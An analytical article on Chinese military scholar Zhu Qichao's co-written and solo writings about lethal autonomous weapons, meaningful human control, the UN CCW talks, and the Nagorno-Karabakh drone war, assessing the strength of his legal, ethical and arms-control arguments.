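# Zhu Qichao on lethal autonomous weapons and human control

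## Who Zhu Qichao is and what the UN talks are about

Zhu Qichao (朱启超) is a Chinese military scholar at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a university of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), who writes on artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons and arms control. Diplomats at the United Nations use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) for weapons that can select and attack human targets without further human action. They have debated since 2014 whether to ban these weapons, regulate them or rely on the existing law of war. States still disagree on which weapons the term covers.

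Zhu works within the Chinese military's research establishment, at NUDT. In a study of Chinese AI weapons, Kania (2020) counts NUDT among the PLA's authoritative institutions, along with the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University. Kania reports that strategists at all three expect AI and intelligent weapons to play a growing and perhaps decisive part in future wars. The Chinese military calls this "intelligentized warfare", meaning war in which AI shapes weapons, command and decisions. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes "intelligentization" as the focus of China's military reforms in recent years. NUDT therefore has a stake in the weapons whose limits Zhu discusses, though an article by one of its researchers is not a statement of PLA doctrine.

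### Posts and publications

In 2019 Zhu, Wang Shu and Long Kun published a Chinese translation of *Army of None*, a widely read American book on autonomous weapons, with World Affairs Press in Beijing. Its author, Paul Scharre, served as a US Army Ranger and later led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons. Zhu's later work uses Scharre's categories. A 2020 article, for example, cites the Chinese edition when it sorts loitering munitions (drones that circle an area and then dive onto a target) into semi-autonomous and fully autonomous types.

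The rest of the record consists of four signed texts, whose bylines are also the main source for Zhu's career. *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will transform future war"; Zhu and Long, 2019) is the most closely related to the subject. It is a fifteen-page review of Scharre's book, published in the second half of 2019 in *China International Strategy Review*, a Peking University journal. Zhu signed it as director of NUDT's Institute for National Security and Military Strategy and as a research fellow at the university's think tank on defence technology strategy. Long Kun was then a master's student and an intern at the think tank. A footnote shows that the two had also translated the book.

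A year later, Zhu, Chen and Long (2020) published *无人机作战与纳卡冲突* ("Drone operations and the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict") in the same journal. It is a military analysis of how Azerbaijan used drones against Armenian forces that autumn, and it discusses LAWS mainly towards the end, among the problems that drones create for international order. By then Zhu was deputy director of the think tank and supervised doctoral students. Long had become a doctoral student, and Chen Xi was studying for a master's degree at NUDT's College of International Relations.

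The third text, *军用人工智能国际安全治理亟待加强* ("International security governance of military AI urgently needs strengthening"), is a commentary that Zhu and Wang (2023) wrote in February 2023 for the *Global Times*, a newspaper in the *People's Daily* group. The occasion was the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague, where more than 60 states had just signed a non-binding call to action. Zhu was still deputy director, and Wang Wenjia was an assistant research fellow at the think tank.

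Zhu is the sole author of only the latest of the four, *AI Empowerment of National Security*. Zhu wrote this policy essay as the think tank's director for issue 9 of the 2025 volume of *Frontiers*, the academic edition of the magazine *People's Forum*. It covers AI in intelligence work, decision-making, infrastructure protection and great-power competition. It does not mention LAWS by name, and its only reference to arms control is a phrase about controlling the militarization of AI through the UN.

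It is hard to tell from these texts what Zhu thinks, because the one essay that is certainly Zhu's own contains the least about autonomous weapons, and the fullest discussion is in a co-written review of someone else's book. Zhu's name comes first on each co-written text, and the co-authors were all junior, which suggests that Zhu at least approved every line but does not show who drafted what. Long had also worked separately on the UN talks with another scholar, Xu Nengwu, and both the review and the drone article cite that work. The passages on diplomacy in those two texts may therefore be more Long's work than Zhu's.

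Searches for further signed texts or recorded remarks by Zhu from 2024 to 2026 found only the 2025 essay, and they found no record of Zhu taking part in the UN talks. Zhu may well have published more, and the meetings' participant lists could still include Zhu.

### Reading a scholar at a military university

Chinese military academics publish in outlets overseen by the party or the state, and their writing on defence is normally reviewed before publication. A published article is therefore decent evidence of which opinions editors and superiors permit, but weaker evidence of what its author privately believes.

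Zhu's silence on an official position is even weaker evidence, and shows neither agreement nor dissent. For example, Zhu and Wang list two Chinese position papers on AI, from December 2021 and November 2022, but leave out the working paper on LAWS that China submitted in the summer of 2022. They were writing a short newspaper column about a summit, so the omission doesn't show that they disagreed with the working paper.

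Some passages are close to obligatory. The 2025 essay opens with a party plenum and a quotation from Xi Jinping, as essays in such journals commonly do, and a Chinese military author risks nothing by criticizing Washington. Zhu and Wang's criticism of Russia is more informative because the setting did not require it. In the same *Global Times* column, they name Russia together with the United States as obstructing arms control on LAWS, although the newspaper is party-owned and Beijing and Moscow had close ties at the time.

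Most of the book review reports Scharre's views, and a claim that Zhu and Long introduce with "Scharre points out" is his. They clearly give their own views in the last pages, where they criticize the book for treating its arms-control proposals too briefly and for an American bias, which they see in its use of the Japanese name for the Diaoyu islands. Elsewhere they often drop the attribution, and the reader has to judge from context whether the two translators are endorsing an argument or paraphrasing it. The 2025 essay is available in English only as an unofficial translation, so single words in that version are weak evidence of what the original says.

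### The treaty, the expert group and the guiding principles

The talks mentioned in Zhu's co-written texts take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that states judge excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The treaty's specific bans and restrictions are in its five protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A rule on autonomous weapons could become the sixth. Ten governments proposed such a protocol in July 2022, according to *致命性自主武器全球治理中"人类控制"的联盟政治* ("The coalition politics of 'human control' in the global governance of lethal autonomous weapons"), a 2023 Tsinghua University report by Zhu Rongsheng, Qiao-Franco and Su. Zhu Rongsheng and Zhu Qichao are different people.

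States held three informal expert meetings starting in 2014, and in 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work. Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of government delegations that universities and campaign groups also attend.

The GGE takes no votes and works by consensus, adopting a text only if no state objects. One delegation can therefore block what every other delegation wants, which favors wording that commits states to little. Zhu and colleagues give an example from August 2018, when participants proposed a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons and the proposal failed because the United States and others opposed it.

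The 11 guiding principles of 2019 show what states can agree on. States accepted that international humanitarian law applies fully to lethal autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. They also agreed that humans can be involved at various stages of a weapon's life, from design to use. The principles are not legally binding and do not specify how much human involvement is enough.

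### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, binds the people who fight, whatever weapons they use. Zhu and Long present three of its rules as the test an autonomous weapon must meet.

- **Distinction** requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and never to attack the latter deliberately.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack when the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military gain.
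- **The rule against unnecessary suffering** outlaws weapons that hurt people beyond any military purpose, such as exploding bullets or chemical weapons.

The last of these hardly applies to autonomous weapons, as the review notes, because autonomy concerns how a weapon reaches a decision, not how it wounds. This also helps explain why the subject has been hard for the CCW. Its protocol on blinding lasers could prohibit weapons designed to cause a specific effect, permanent blindness. An autonomous weapon, however, may fire an ordinary missile with ordinary effects. It differs in its software and in the place of a human in the chain of decisions, and an inspector cannot see either by looking at the missile.

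### Why definition and human control became the main disputes

A treaty has to identify what it covers, and states could not agree on that. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a broad approach in *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016) ("Views of the ICRC on autonomous weapon systems"), a paper it presented to a CCW expert meeting. It counts any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention as autonomous. The ICRC accepts that this definition includes some weapons already in service and regards this as an advantage, because governments can then test their legal and ethical judgements on real machines. Other participants preferred a narrow definition limited to the most worrying systems.

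The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which countries a treaty would affect. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that finds and attacks enemy radars with no further human supervision. Zhu and colleagues call it one of the few fully autonomous weapons in the world and list Chile, India, South Korea and Turkey among its buyers. It is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, but a definition limited to weapons that target people might exclude it because it attacks equipment, even though the crew beside the radar would be in no less danger. A narrow enough definition could leave every existing arsenal unaffected, while a broad one could cover air-defence systems that navies and armies have used for decades and that their owners will not readily put up for negotiation.

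For a time the GGE argued over the meaning of "automated", "autonomous" and "intelligent" without reaching agreement. According to Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues, the idea of human control moved the discussion forward. Delegates could discuss what people should continue to do without first agreeing on how to define the machine. In June 2020 the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute proposed three practical forms of control: limits on the weapon itself, limits on where it operates, and human supervision of its use.

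The usual phrase is "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon to be responsible for each use of force. The word "meaningful" rules out nominal control, such as that of an operator who approves hundreds of targets at two seconds each and has no time to learn anything about them. The phrase has no agreed definition. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes it as a scholars' concept and not an official military term. The Chinese working group behind the glossary takes it to mean that a human confirms the critical steps, such as verifying the target and authorising the strike, and does not rely entirely on the machine's sensors and predictions.

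Governments with opposed aims could all adopt the phrase because it was vague, but they then disagreed about what it meant. The United States at first preferred "human judgement" and argued in 2018 that no fixed standard of it could suit every situation. In June 2021 it submitted a joint paper with Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan, and in March 2022 these five countries and South Korea proposed voluntary principles and good practices covering a weapon's whole life. A coalition of developing states, including Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, opposed them and wants a binding treaty. The coalition had grown to thirteen members by December 2022, and China joined neither group. Some developing countries hold that no machine should have the power to kill, however good it becomes.

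Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues held 21 interviews with delegates and sat in on six GGE meetings to learn why the two camps read the same words so differently. They point to unequal capacity for weapons research and to weaker states' fear that others will test new weapons on their territory, as the nuclear powers did in the South Pacific. They also found that some poorer countries sent only one delegate or an intern, and some sent nobody to certain discussions, which left much of the detailed argument about "appropriate" control to the states with weapons to protect.

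## Zhu's case for keeping life-and-death decisions with people

Zhu makes the case most fully in a 2019 review, written with Long Kun, of Scharre's *Army of None*. The book's main question is whether armies may hand life-and-death decisions in battle to machines, and most of the review's reasoning is Scharre's.

Zhu had already made part of the case as sole author of a short English op-ed, *AI and the next revolution in military defense*, published in *China Daily* in June 2017. Zhu (2017) warned that malware could turn an AI system against innocent people and that a war fought with AI "may undermine the rules of human morality". Zhu did not say in the op-ed which decisions people should keep.

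### What makes a weapon autonomous

Zhu and Long report that Scharre defines autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task by itself, which implies no soul or free will. He classifies systems by the task the machine performs, the role people keep, and the machine's complexity. An old thermostat that trips at a set temperature is "automatic", a programmable one that weighs several inputs is "automated", and a driverless car that plans its own route to a destination is "autonomous". The more complex a system is, the harder it is for its user to predict.

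The classification by human role uses the OODA loop, American fighter pilot John Boyd's model of combat, in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A person can have one of three positions relative to the loop.

| Type of weapon | Place of the person | What the person does | Example in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | In the loop | Authorises the next step, for which the machine waits | Precision-guided munitions |
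| Supervised autonomous | On the loop | Watches, and steps in if necessary | The Aegis naval combat system |
| Fully autonomous | Out of the loop | Nothing, once the weapon is running | The Harpy drone |

The reviewers themselves call this classification concise and clear. It describes how a weapon is used better than it describes the weapon itself, since some weapons can move between categories. Patriot air-defence crews, for example, could approve each shot or let the battery fire unless somebody stopped it.

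The review also defines autonomous weapons inconsistently. It gives Scharre's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can by itself search for a target, decide to attack it and attack it, but then includes semi-autonomous weapons alongside supervised and fully autonomous ones. A semi-autonomous weapon doesn't meet that definition because it needs a person's decision to attack. Even limited to the other two types, the term is much broader than China's official definition of an unacceptable weapon.

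### The argument from the law of war

The central argument is legal, and it has three steps:

1. The law of war dates from a time when people directed everything on the battlefield, and it binds people, not machines.
2. An act of killing stays under that law only if someone whom the law binds has decided on it.
3. For the law to keep governing autonomous weapons, people must therefore keep control of life-and-death decisions.

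Zhu and Long credit the first step to Scharre and say that he hits the nail on the head. The argument also needs the second step, though neither they nor Scharre states it. The review then states the conclusion without attributing it to anyone. Zhu and Long add that giving machines complete power over life and death would "without doubt" free the conduct of war from legal restraint, which is their clearest endorsement of anything in the book.

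The second step is the weak one, because a commander who launches an autonomous weapon is still a person bound by the law, however much the weapon does by itself. A commander who sends a weapon that behaves unpredictably into a crowded town has broken the law.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual starts from the same premise but reaches a more permissive conclusion. Scharre quotes it in an extract from his 2018 book, which the ICRC published on its law and policy blog. According to the manual, the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, and a weapon does not have to make legal determinations even if it can determine whether to fire. The premise therefore requires an accountable person to make a decision that covers the killing, but it does not settle how closely that decision must fit each death.

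In the same extract, Scharre bases his own answer on the word "attack". The Geneva Conventions define attacks as "acts of violence", in the plural, so he reasons that one attack can include many engagements and that a person need not approve every target. The person must judge that the attack is lawful and know enough about the targets, the weapon, the surroundings and the context to do so. The weapon's autonomy must also be limited in time, space, possible targets and means, because a judgement made today may be wrong once circumstances change. Within those limits, he writes, a weapon that searches for, chooses and attacks targets by itself would be lawful. This description almost exactly matches the review's definition of an autonomous weapon.

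Zhu and Long leave all of this out, and their conclusion fits at least three rules. If a person had to approve each strike, the Harpy would be illegal. If supervision were enough, Aegis would be allowed, but the Harpy would not be unless somebody could call it back. If limits set before launch were enough, a Harpy on a short flight over a stretch of sea without civilian radars might be allowed too. The reviewers' demand for "control" of life-and-death decisions sounds like the strictest rule, but they condemn a machine with "complete" power, and that wording is also compatible with the loosest rule.

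A later glossary of AI terms gives a more definite answer, though Zhu is just one of 14 people whom CISS lists as its working group. The glossary came out of a dialogue between Chinese and American experts, and a speaker at a Brookings (2025) event said it was published the previous August. It requires a human to confirm the strike, which puts the person in the loop, but other entries are looser. "Controllability" requires only that people can direct, supervise, suspend or stop a system and that a human bears final responsibility. In the entry for "target confirmation", the AI system checks whether a target is a legitimate object of attack under the laws of war.

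CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* explains that the glossary draws on terms from official and authoritative documents on both sides. It is therefore poor evidence for a single view, and even weaker evidence for Zhu's.

### Could a machine follow the rules?

Zhu and Long also argue that machines would break the law of war because they are not good enough at applying it. They go through the rules in turn, mostly following Scharre.

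On distinction, they grant that neural networks recognise objects accurately, but only when the target is "cooperative", meaning that it reveals itself, as a radar does by its emissions. Camouflage and clutter make recognition much harder, and an enemy can deliberately deceive the network. Telling soldiers from civilians is even harder. Soldiers, police, insurgents and bystanders mix in real fighting, and the reviewers remark that trained professionals struggle to tell them apart, and that a cold and rigid machine would struggle more.

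Proportionality is easy to satisfy in space or the deep sea, where there are no civilians to harm. Satisfying it in a town requires a kind of moral reasoning that the reviewers say AI had not achieved. They consider the duty to take feasible precautions less definite, because what is feasible depends on the surroundings and the available weapons.

The law also protects fighters who have been captured, have surrendered, or are too badly hurt to go on. A machine could fairly easily avoid attacking prisoners, but real surrender and injury are harder to recognize because enemies can fake both, and detecting the fake means reading a person's intention. A weapon that held its fire at every raised hand would soon be useless, but ignoring the gesture would mean killing people who had given up.

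The reviewers conclude that the AI of 2019 could hardly meet the core principles of the law. They also note that AI had won at poker, quizzes and Go, and they leave open whether later systems might meet those principles or whether autonomous weapons need their own new rules. This part of the case therefore weakens as machines improve, but the argument that the law binds only people would hold even for a machine with perfect judgement.

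Scharre's book is also more permissive here than the review suggests. He argues that the weapon need not judge proportionality, so long as people use it in ways that respect the rule. For example, a commander could decide in advance how many civilian deaths a type of target would justify. The machine would then only have to count the people nearby and call off the strike if there were more than that number. The commander would make the moral judgement, though counting the people would still be hard.

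### Who answers for a mistake

An accountability gap arises when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully and nobody can be held responsible. Zhu and Long give two reasons to worry about it. First, punishing the guilty gives victims and their families some justice and deters further crimes, and neither happens if there is nobody to punish. Second, and more dangerous in their view, killing becomes casual when no one expects to be held responsible for it.

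The argument about responsibility is the part of the case most likely to be Zhu's own view, because Zhu had made it alone in a 2017 op-ed. The op-ed lists the people who might share the blame if drones cause a humanitarian catastrophe: the pilot, the programmer, the procurement officer, the commander, "and more". Because some systems keep a person in the loop and others don't, Zhu expected it to be harder to assign responsibility for AI mistakes than for human ones.

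Scharre is less troubled than the review implies. In the book he argues that a gap in responsibility opens only when a weapon behaves unpredictably, since otherwise the person who launched it is plainly responsible. He adds that accidents already happen for which no one is to blame, and that states are responsible for what their armed forces do. A Chinese legal commentary that the ICRC (2019) published that May also proposes holding states responsible if they make or transfer AI weapons in breach of international law, and requiring them to provide legal advisers to designers and programmers. States can pay compensation, but holding them responsible does little about Zhu and Long's second worry, that soldiers may stop feeling answerable.

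The reviewers also report Scharre's low opinion of "public conscience" as a ground for arms control, but they wrongly give as one reason that the concept is not written into international law. It appears in the Martens clause, which protects people under "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Scharre objects that lawyers dispute the clause's force and that nobody can measure a conscience.

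### Mercy, guilt and dignity

Zhu and Long call the chapter on ethics the most brilliant part of the book. Scharre, who served in Afghanistan, describes a little girl who was scouting for the Taliban. His team did not shoot her, though the law would have allowed them to and a machine would not have hesitated. Zhu and Long say this touches on an essential difference between people and machines, because moral judgement based on empathy is part of what makes someone human.

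The rest of the review mostly reports existing arguments, starting with those about the consequences of autonomous weapons. These weapons might kill more people because machines feel no mercy. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected cases of soldiers who caught an enemy off guard and let him live, which would no longer happen. Autonomous weapons might also remove the guilt that restrains people from killing. People usually feel some guilt even when they kill with a remote-controlled missile, but if the machine chooses the victims, there may be nobody who feels the need to stop.

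However, machines do not rape, torture or murder prisoners out of rage or revenge. They might aim better than people, as guided bombs improved on unguided ones. Engineers might build an "ethical governor" into them, software that blocks an unlawful shot, or use the same technology to advise soldiers who are about to commit a crime.

The argument from mercy is weaker than it looks in the review. Scharre warns in *Army of None* that such moments of mercy are rare compared with the many engagements in which soldiers fire, a warning the reviewers omit. Heller (2023) objects more broadly that critics of these weapons compare them with an idealised human soldier who perceives accurately and understands rationally. Whether the weapons or human soldiers kill fewer civilians is an empirical question. Scharre's book could not settle it, and the political scientist Guangyu Qiao-Franco, in a profile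 by Radboud University, describes opinion as still divided. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) sensibly proposes that, in the meantime, a state that wants to use such a weapon must show that the weapon compares well with people.

The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that an algorithm kills arbitrarily, because nobody has deliberated over the life it takes, and that this violates human dignity even if fewer people die. Zhu and Long give Scharre's reply at length. He says that no law or tradition has ever granted soldiers a dignified death at the enemy's hands, and that there is no dignity in dying by machine gun, by bomb or in an ethnic massacre, so Asaro's complaint is really about war.

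The reviewers call this reply sharp but do not say they accept it. In the next paragraph, without naming Scharre, they write that autonomous weapons could take away decisions that have always been the duty of military professionals, and that fully autonomous ones could remove feeling from war and make killing inhuman. This is close to the complaint Scharre has just dismissed. They may be loosely paraphrasing him, since he also discusses the soldier's profession. If this is their own view, they lean towards Asaro more than they acknowledge in their summary of the debate.

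### Two accidents and the human fail-safe

The practical argument rests on two accidents. In Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down an allied Tornado jet after mistaking it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In the Persian Gulf in 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after mistaking it for an F-14 fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Zhu and Long attribute the first accident to too much trust in automation and the second to too little. They conclude that only the right amount of trust, in the right setting, prevents such accidents.

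Neither accident involved a fully autonomous weapon, and having a person in the loop did not prevent either one. The captain of the *Vincennes* gave the order to fire, and according to Scharre's book, a 22-year-old lieutenant just out of training made the decision in the Patriot battery. The reviewers also overstate the evidence of distrust on the *Vincennes*. Scharre blames human error in a confused gun battle and says more automation might have helped, since the airliner was flying a commercial route and sending an identification signal.

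A third case from the book would have supported the reviewers' argument better. Days after the Tornado's loss, another Patriot crew's screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. When the commander ordered the launchers to readiness, the battery, which was in automatic mode, fired at once. Its missiles hit an American F-18 and killed the pilot.

Zhu and Long therefore adopt Scharre's conclusion that trust needs verification and that a person must be able to intervene effectively as a "fail-safe" or "circuit breaker". Scharre divides what people do in a weapon system into three jobs: operating it, stopping it when it goes wrong, and making the moral judgement. He expects the operator's job to shrink as autonomy grows, while the other two become more important.

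His favourable examples are the US Navy's submarine safety programme and Aegis, which the *Vincennes* also carried. In the book, Aegis captains choose the rules for automatic fire themselves, and an officer holds a key that physically cuts off the weapons. Patriot crews in 2003 depended on rules that designers had written years before. Training, authority and a working switch made the difference, and a law that only required a human in the loop would not guarantee any of them.

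Speed also limits what the fail-safe can do. In the same review, Zhu and Long repeat Scharre's warning of a "flash war" in cyberspace, where systems react to each other in microseconds and the damage may be complete before anyone notices. No supervisor could intervene in time, so people could control such a system only through limits they set beforehand, which is the loosest of the three readings of the legal argument.

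### The claim that states already agree

Near the end of their review, Zhu and Long write that states have reached a basic consensus on keeping necessary human intervention as a bottom line. They don't attribute this to anyone, so it is probably their own assessment. In the ICRC extract, Scharre had similarly taken the various phrases about human control and judgement to suggest broad agreement that people have some irreducible role.

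This is a fair statement of the bottom line, given the 2019 guiding principles, though no delegation had to give up a weapon to accept them. But "necessary" doesn't specify how much control is enough, a dispute that Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues still found unresolved four years later. Qiao-Franco, who co-wrote that report, says in the Radboud University profile that for some countries human control means that only commanders may press the button.

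## Zhu on military advantage and the prospects for a treaty

The demand that people keep making life-and-death decisions conflicts with armies' reasons for wanting autonomous weapons. Zhu and Long list three of these reasons in their 2019 review, which also argues for human control. They don't attribute the reasons to others in the text, but their footnotes for the first two cite Pentagon and US Air Force planning documents.

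The first reason is manpower. One American Predator drone needs dozens of people to fly it and analyse its data, but a more autonomous drone would need far fewer. The second is speed, because the side that completes the OODA loop faster and more accurately is more likely to win. The US military hopes that autonomous weapons will shorten the loop to microseconds or less, which would matter most when many missiles arrive at once. The third is that weapons under human control depend on communications, which an enemy can jam or cut, while an autonomous weapon could keep operating without them.

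These advantages allow different degrees of human control. An army that saves on operators can still keep a supervisor, though one person may have to watch many machines. An army that relies on speed cannot have a person approve each shot. A weapon that has lost its communications link cannot receive approval or a recall order, so its only limits are those its users set before launch.

Zhu and Long report Scharre's view that mixed teams of people and machines, which he calls "centaur warfighters", will usually fight best, and they don't object to it. But Scharre favors supervised autonomy when people would react too slowly, and full autonomy when communications fail. Both situations would be common in a war between well-equipped armies.

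They also report that he is undecided about whether autonomous weapons make war between states more likely. A weapon that needs no satellite link gives the enemy less reason to attack satellites early in a crisis, but leaders may be unable to stop it once fighting starts. Scharre compares this with the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because news of the peace agreement had not reached them.

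### The drone war in Nagorno-Karabakh

A year later, in autumn 2020, Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region that both peoples claimed. Zhu, Chen and Long wrote their article on the war within weeks of the fighting. They relied partly on claims by the two armies and on Azerbaijani media, so some of the reported losses are uncertain.

In their account, drones gave Azerbaijan control of the air and cancelled much of the defenders' advantage in the mountains. The drones stayed overhead for long periods, found air-defence batteries and command posts, and struck them or guided artillery onto them. Azerbaijan attacked air defences first, then armour and transport, and finally soldiers, partly to frighten the survivors. It also put videos of the strikes online, which the authors say raised morale at home.

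They attribute this success largely to Armenian complacency. After a four-day clash in 2016, in which Armenia said it had shot down six drones, Azerbaijan revised its military doctrine and bought better aircraft. Armenia's air-defence chief said its forces could handle any present or future drone attack, and a deputy defence minister said there was no need for expensive Israeli drones because ordinary grenade launchers could hit the target. By 2020 Azerbaijan had 13 types of drone, 11 of them from Israel, and its stock included about 250 loitering munitions. It had also brought the TB2, an armed Turkish drone, into effective service within about three months. Turkey backed the offensive, while other outside powers did little to stop it.

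Zhu, Chen and Long doubt that drones will keep producing such results. Canada suspended exports of the TB2's imaging and targeting equipment, the Canadian firm Bombardier stopped supplying engines, and Turkey reportedly had only 40 to 50 of the aircraft left. Russian media said that Russian jamming had brought down several more. Zhu and his co-authors therefore expect opponents to catch up. They argue that only countries with protection against jamming and access to satellite systems, their own or an ally's, will be able to use drones effectively.

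However, jamming is also a reason to build drones that need no link, as the 2019 review pointed out. The authors do not make this connection, but they predict that small drones will become semi-autonomous "or even fully autonomous" and attack in swarms. If ten drones attack and the defenders shoot down seven, the other three can still carry out the attack. They see no great technical obstacle to a semi-autonomous drone that waits over an area, attacks if it finds something valuable and otherwise flies home. They advise any aspiring drone power to build strong counter-drone defences as well. In this part of the article they do not ask who should approve a strike.

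They turn to law and ethics only afterwards, noting that militants in Afghanistan disguised themselves among civilians, which made it hard for drones to tell them apart. They cite figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, showing that 14,040 confirmed American strikes since 2010 killed about 9,000 people, at least 910 of them civilians, including some 300 children. They also cite research by Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer, who found that people resist killing less as their distance from the victim grows.

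This evidence concerns drones whose human crews decided when to fire, so it cannot show that autonomy would make things worse. The authors also argue that cheap drones, which put no pilot at risk, tempt governments into war, and they present this as a problem of proportionality. The worry is serious, but a government that goes to war too readily could still fight with proportionate strikes.

Proliferation worries them at least as much. They estimate that 24 countries had armed drones, though their source dates from 2014. They argue that Israeli and Turkish drone exports upset the balance between Azerbaijan and Armenia by leading Azerbaijan to believe it could win by surprise. They blame the United States and Israel for loosening export limits but do not discuss China's own exports of armed drones. Criminals and terrorists can also adapt civilian drones.

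In their article's abstract, Zhu, Chen and Long count drones "with a certain degree of autonomy" among LAWS, a far lower threshold than is usual in the UN talks. The TB2 has a remote crew, and they class the Harop, one of Azerbaijan's Israeli loitering munitions, as semi-autonomous. They add that its manufacturer would not say whether it could also attack radars entirely by itself. The body of the article refers to armed drones with a high degree of autonomy, so the abstract may be loosely worded. The abstract is therefore weak evidence that Zhu wants a treaty to cover ordinary armed drones.

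### Algorithms as decision-makers

The 2025 essay, which Zhu wrote alone, presents human judgement mainly as a source of error. Zhu argues that officials cannot absorb all the information they receive, that bureaucracies distort it on the way up, and that leaders are prone to groupthink. Zhu says AI can help with all three problems. In Zhu's account, security decisions once relied on expert experience and limited data, but now follow a model of "data-driven + algorithmic optimization + human supervision".

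Zhu also says that in some settings AI systems have gone from being aids to being "decision-making subjects". The examples are software that blocks cyberattacks automatically and systems that redeploy troops as a situation changes. Neither involves a decision to kill a particular person, though moving troops puts lives at risk.

Other examples in the essay are closer to the use of force. Zhu reports that four AI systems in the US Army's Project Convergence exercises cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from several hours to less than a minute. Zhu classes them as decision support, which implies that a commander still chooses, though with only seconds to do so. Zhu also mentions an American four-legged robot with a rifle and AI target detection, and a South Korean plan for 90 AI combat pilot units by 2028, but does not specify who would authorise these machines to fire.

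Zhu does warn that the reasoning of a deep neural network may be impossible to explain, which can hide systematic bias, and that several AI systems working together may behave in ways nobody predicted. Opaque algorithms may also cause "traditional political accountability mechanisms" to fail. This is a broader version of the older worry about an accountability gap, covering security decisions in general and not only unlawful killing.

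Some of the remedies Zhu recommends are technical. They include explainable AI, meaning methods that show why a system produced a result, and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software meets a written specification. Both would help with some faults, but a proof can cover only what engineers have specified, and nobody has fully specified what counts as a civilian or a sincere surrender.

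Zhu also proposes institutional oversight graded by how an AI system is used, with audits of algorithms, ethical review and a "negative list" for core areas of national security. In Chinese regulation, a negative list usually sets out what is forbidden or restricted and allows the rest. Such a list could bar machines from deciding to kill, but Zhu does not say what should be on it and does not discuss a ban on LAWS.

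Zhu discusses AI as a decision-maker under the heading of trends, and that passage mostly describes what is already happening. The essay as a whole is less neutral. It opens with a call to speed up the use of AI in national security, and Zhu presents the move from human-led decisions to cooperation between people and machines as an improvement. Zhu appears to recommend AI for security decisions and to approve of machines making some of them, but not to recommend that a machine decide whom to kill.

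"Human supervision" normally puts a person on the loop, which would satisfy the 2019 demand unless it is read most strictly, as requiring a person to approve every strike. So Zhu does not contradict the review, although the essay has no equivalent of the review's firm sentence about life-and-death decisions. Zhu may have changed emphasis as AI improved. It is just as possible that the argument did not belong in an essay on strengthening China's security, or that Long had cared more about it than Zhu did.

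### Why Zhu expected no early treaty

Zhu and Long were already pessimistic about arms control in their 2019 review. Scharre had studied past attempts and found that success depended on how horrible a weapon seemed, how useful it was, and whether the countries concerned cooperated. Zhu and Long report his three reasons for the slow progress on autonomous weapons: states did not agree on a definition, nobody knew how armies would use the weapons or with what effect, and each government was protecting its own interests. Worse, no major military power had joined the campaign groups that were doing most of the pushing for a ban, although such powers had led most successful bans.

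He suggests four ways forward: a ban on fully autonomous weapons, a ban on those that target people, a code of conduct, or a general principle about human judgement in war. Zhu and Long find his treatment too brief, but they do not choose an option or develop one themselves. In the Karabakh article, Zhu and two co-authors add "military temptation" to the obstacles, and the war they describe could only have increased that temptation.

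In their 2023 *Global Times* column, Zhu and Wang welcomed the REAIM call to action as reinforcing existing consensus, but pointed out that it was mild and that Israel, a leader in AI, had not signed. They thought a UN agreement like those on chemical and biological weapons was still a long way off.

Their first reason is that states are divided. Developing countries, represented by the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Union, want a binding agreement, while some developed countries, represented by the European Union, prefer a political declaration. Russia and the United States "strongly obstruct" arms control altogether. Zhu and Wang single out the United States for insisting that military AI has humanitarian benefits and for firmly opposing a treaty ban. They do not place China in any of these camps.

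Second, they blame great-power rivalry, which they consider the worst since the Cold War. The organisers had not invited Russia to The Hague because of the war in Ukraine, so it could not sign. Third, they accuse the United States of building technology barriers in chips and 5G, which hinder joint work on the risks of unexplainable AI. This is the weakest of the three reasons because, although export controls may sour relations, governments can agree not to use a weapon without sharing the technology behind it, as they did with nuclear arms limits during the Cold War.

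Zhu and Wang regard military use of AI as inevitable, so their proposal is modest. They want China, the United States and Russia to talk more and explore confidence-building measures, to prevent misuse of AI from escalating a conflict or causing a humanitarian disaster. They do not name any specific measures. The choice of countries makes sense, since a consensus body cannot adopt a treaty over American or Russian objections. But Zhu and Wang do not explain why two governments they accuse of obstruction would change course.

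### The forecast and events since 2023

The REAIM summits went worse than the column had suggested. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action in 2024, but China did not. Hiebert and Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* both report that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration. That summit took place on 4 and 5 February 2026, although Hiebert at one point dates the declaration to 2025.

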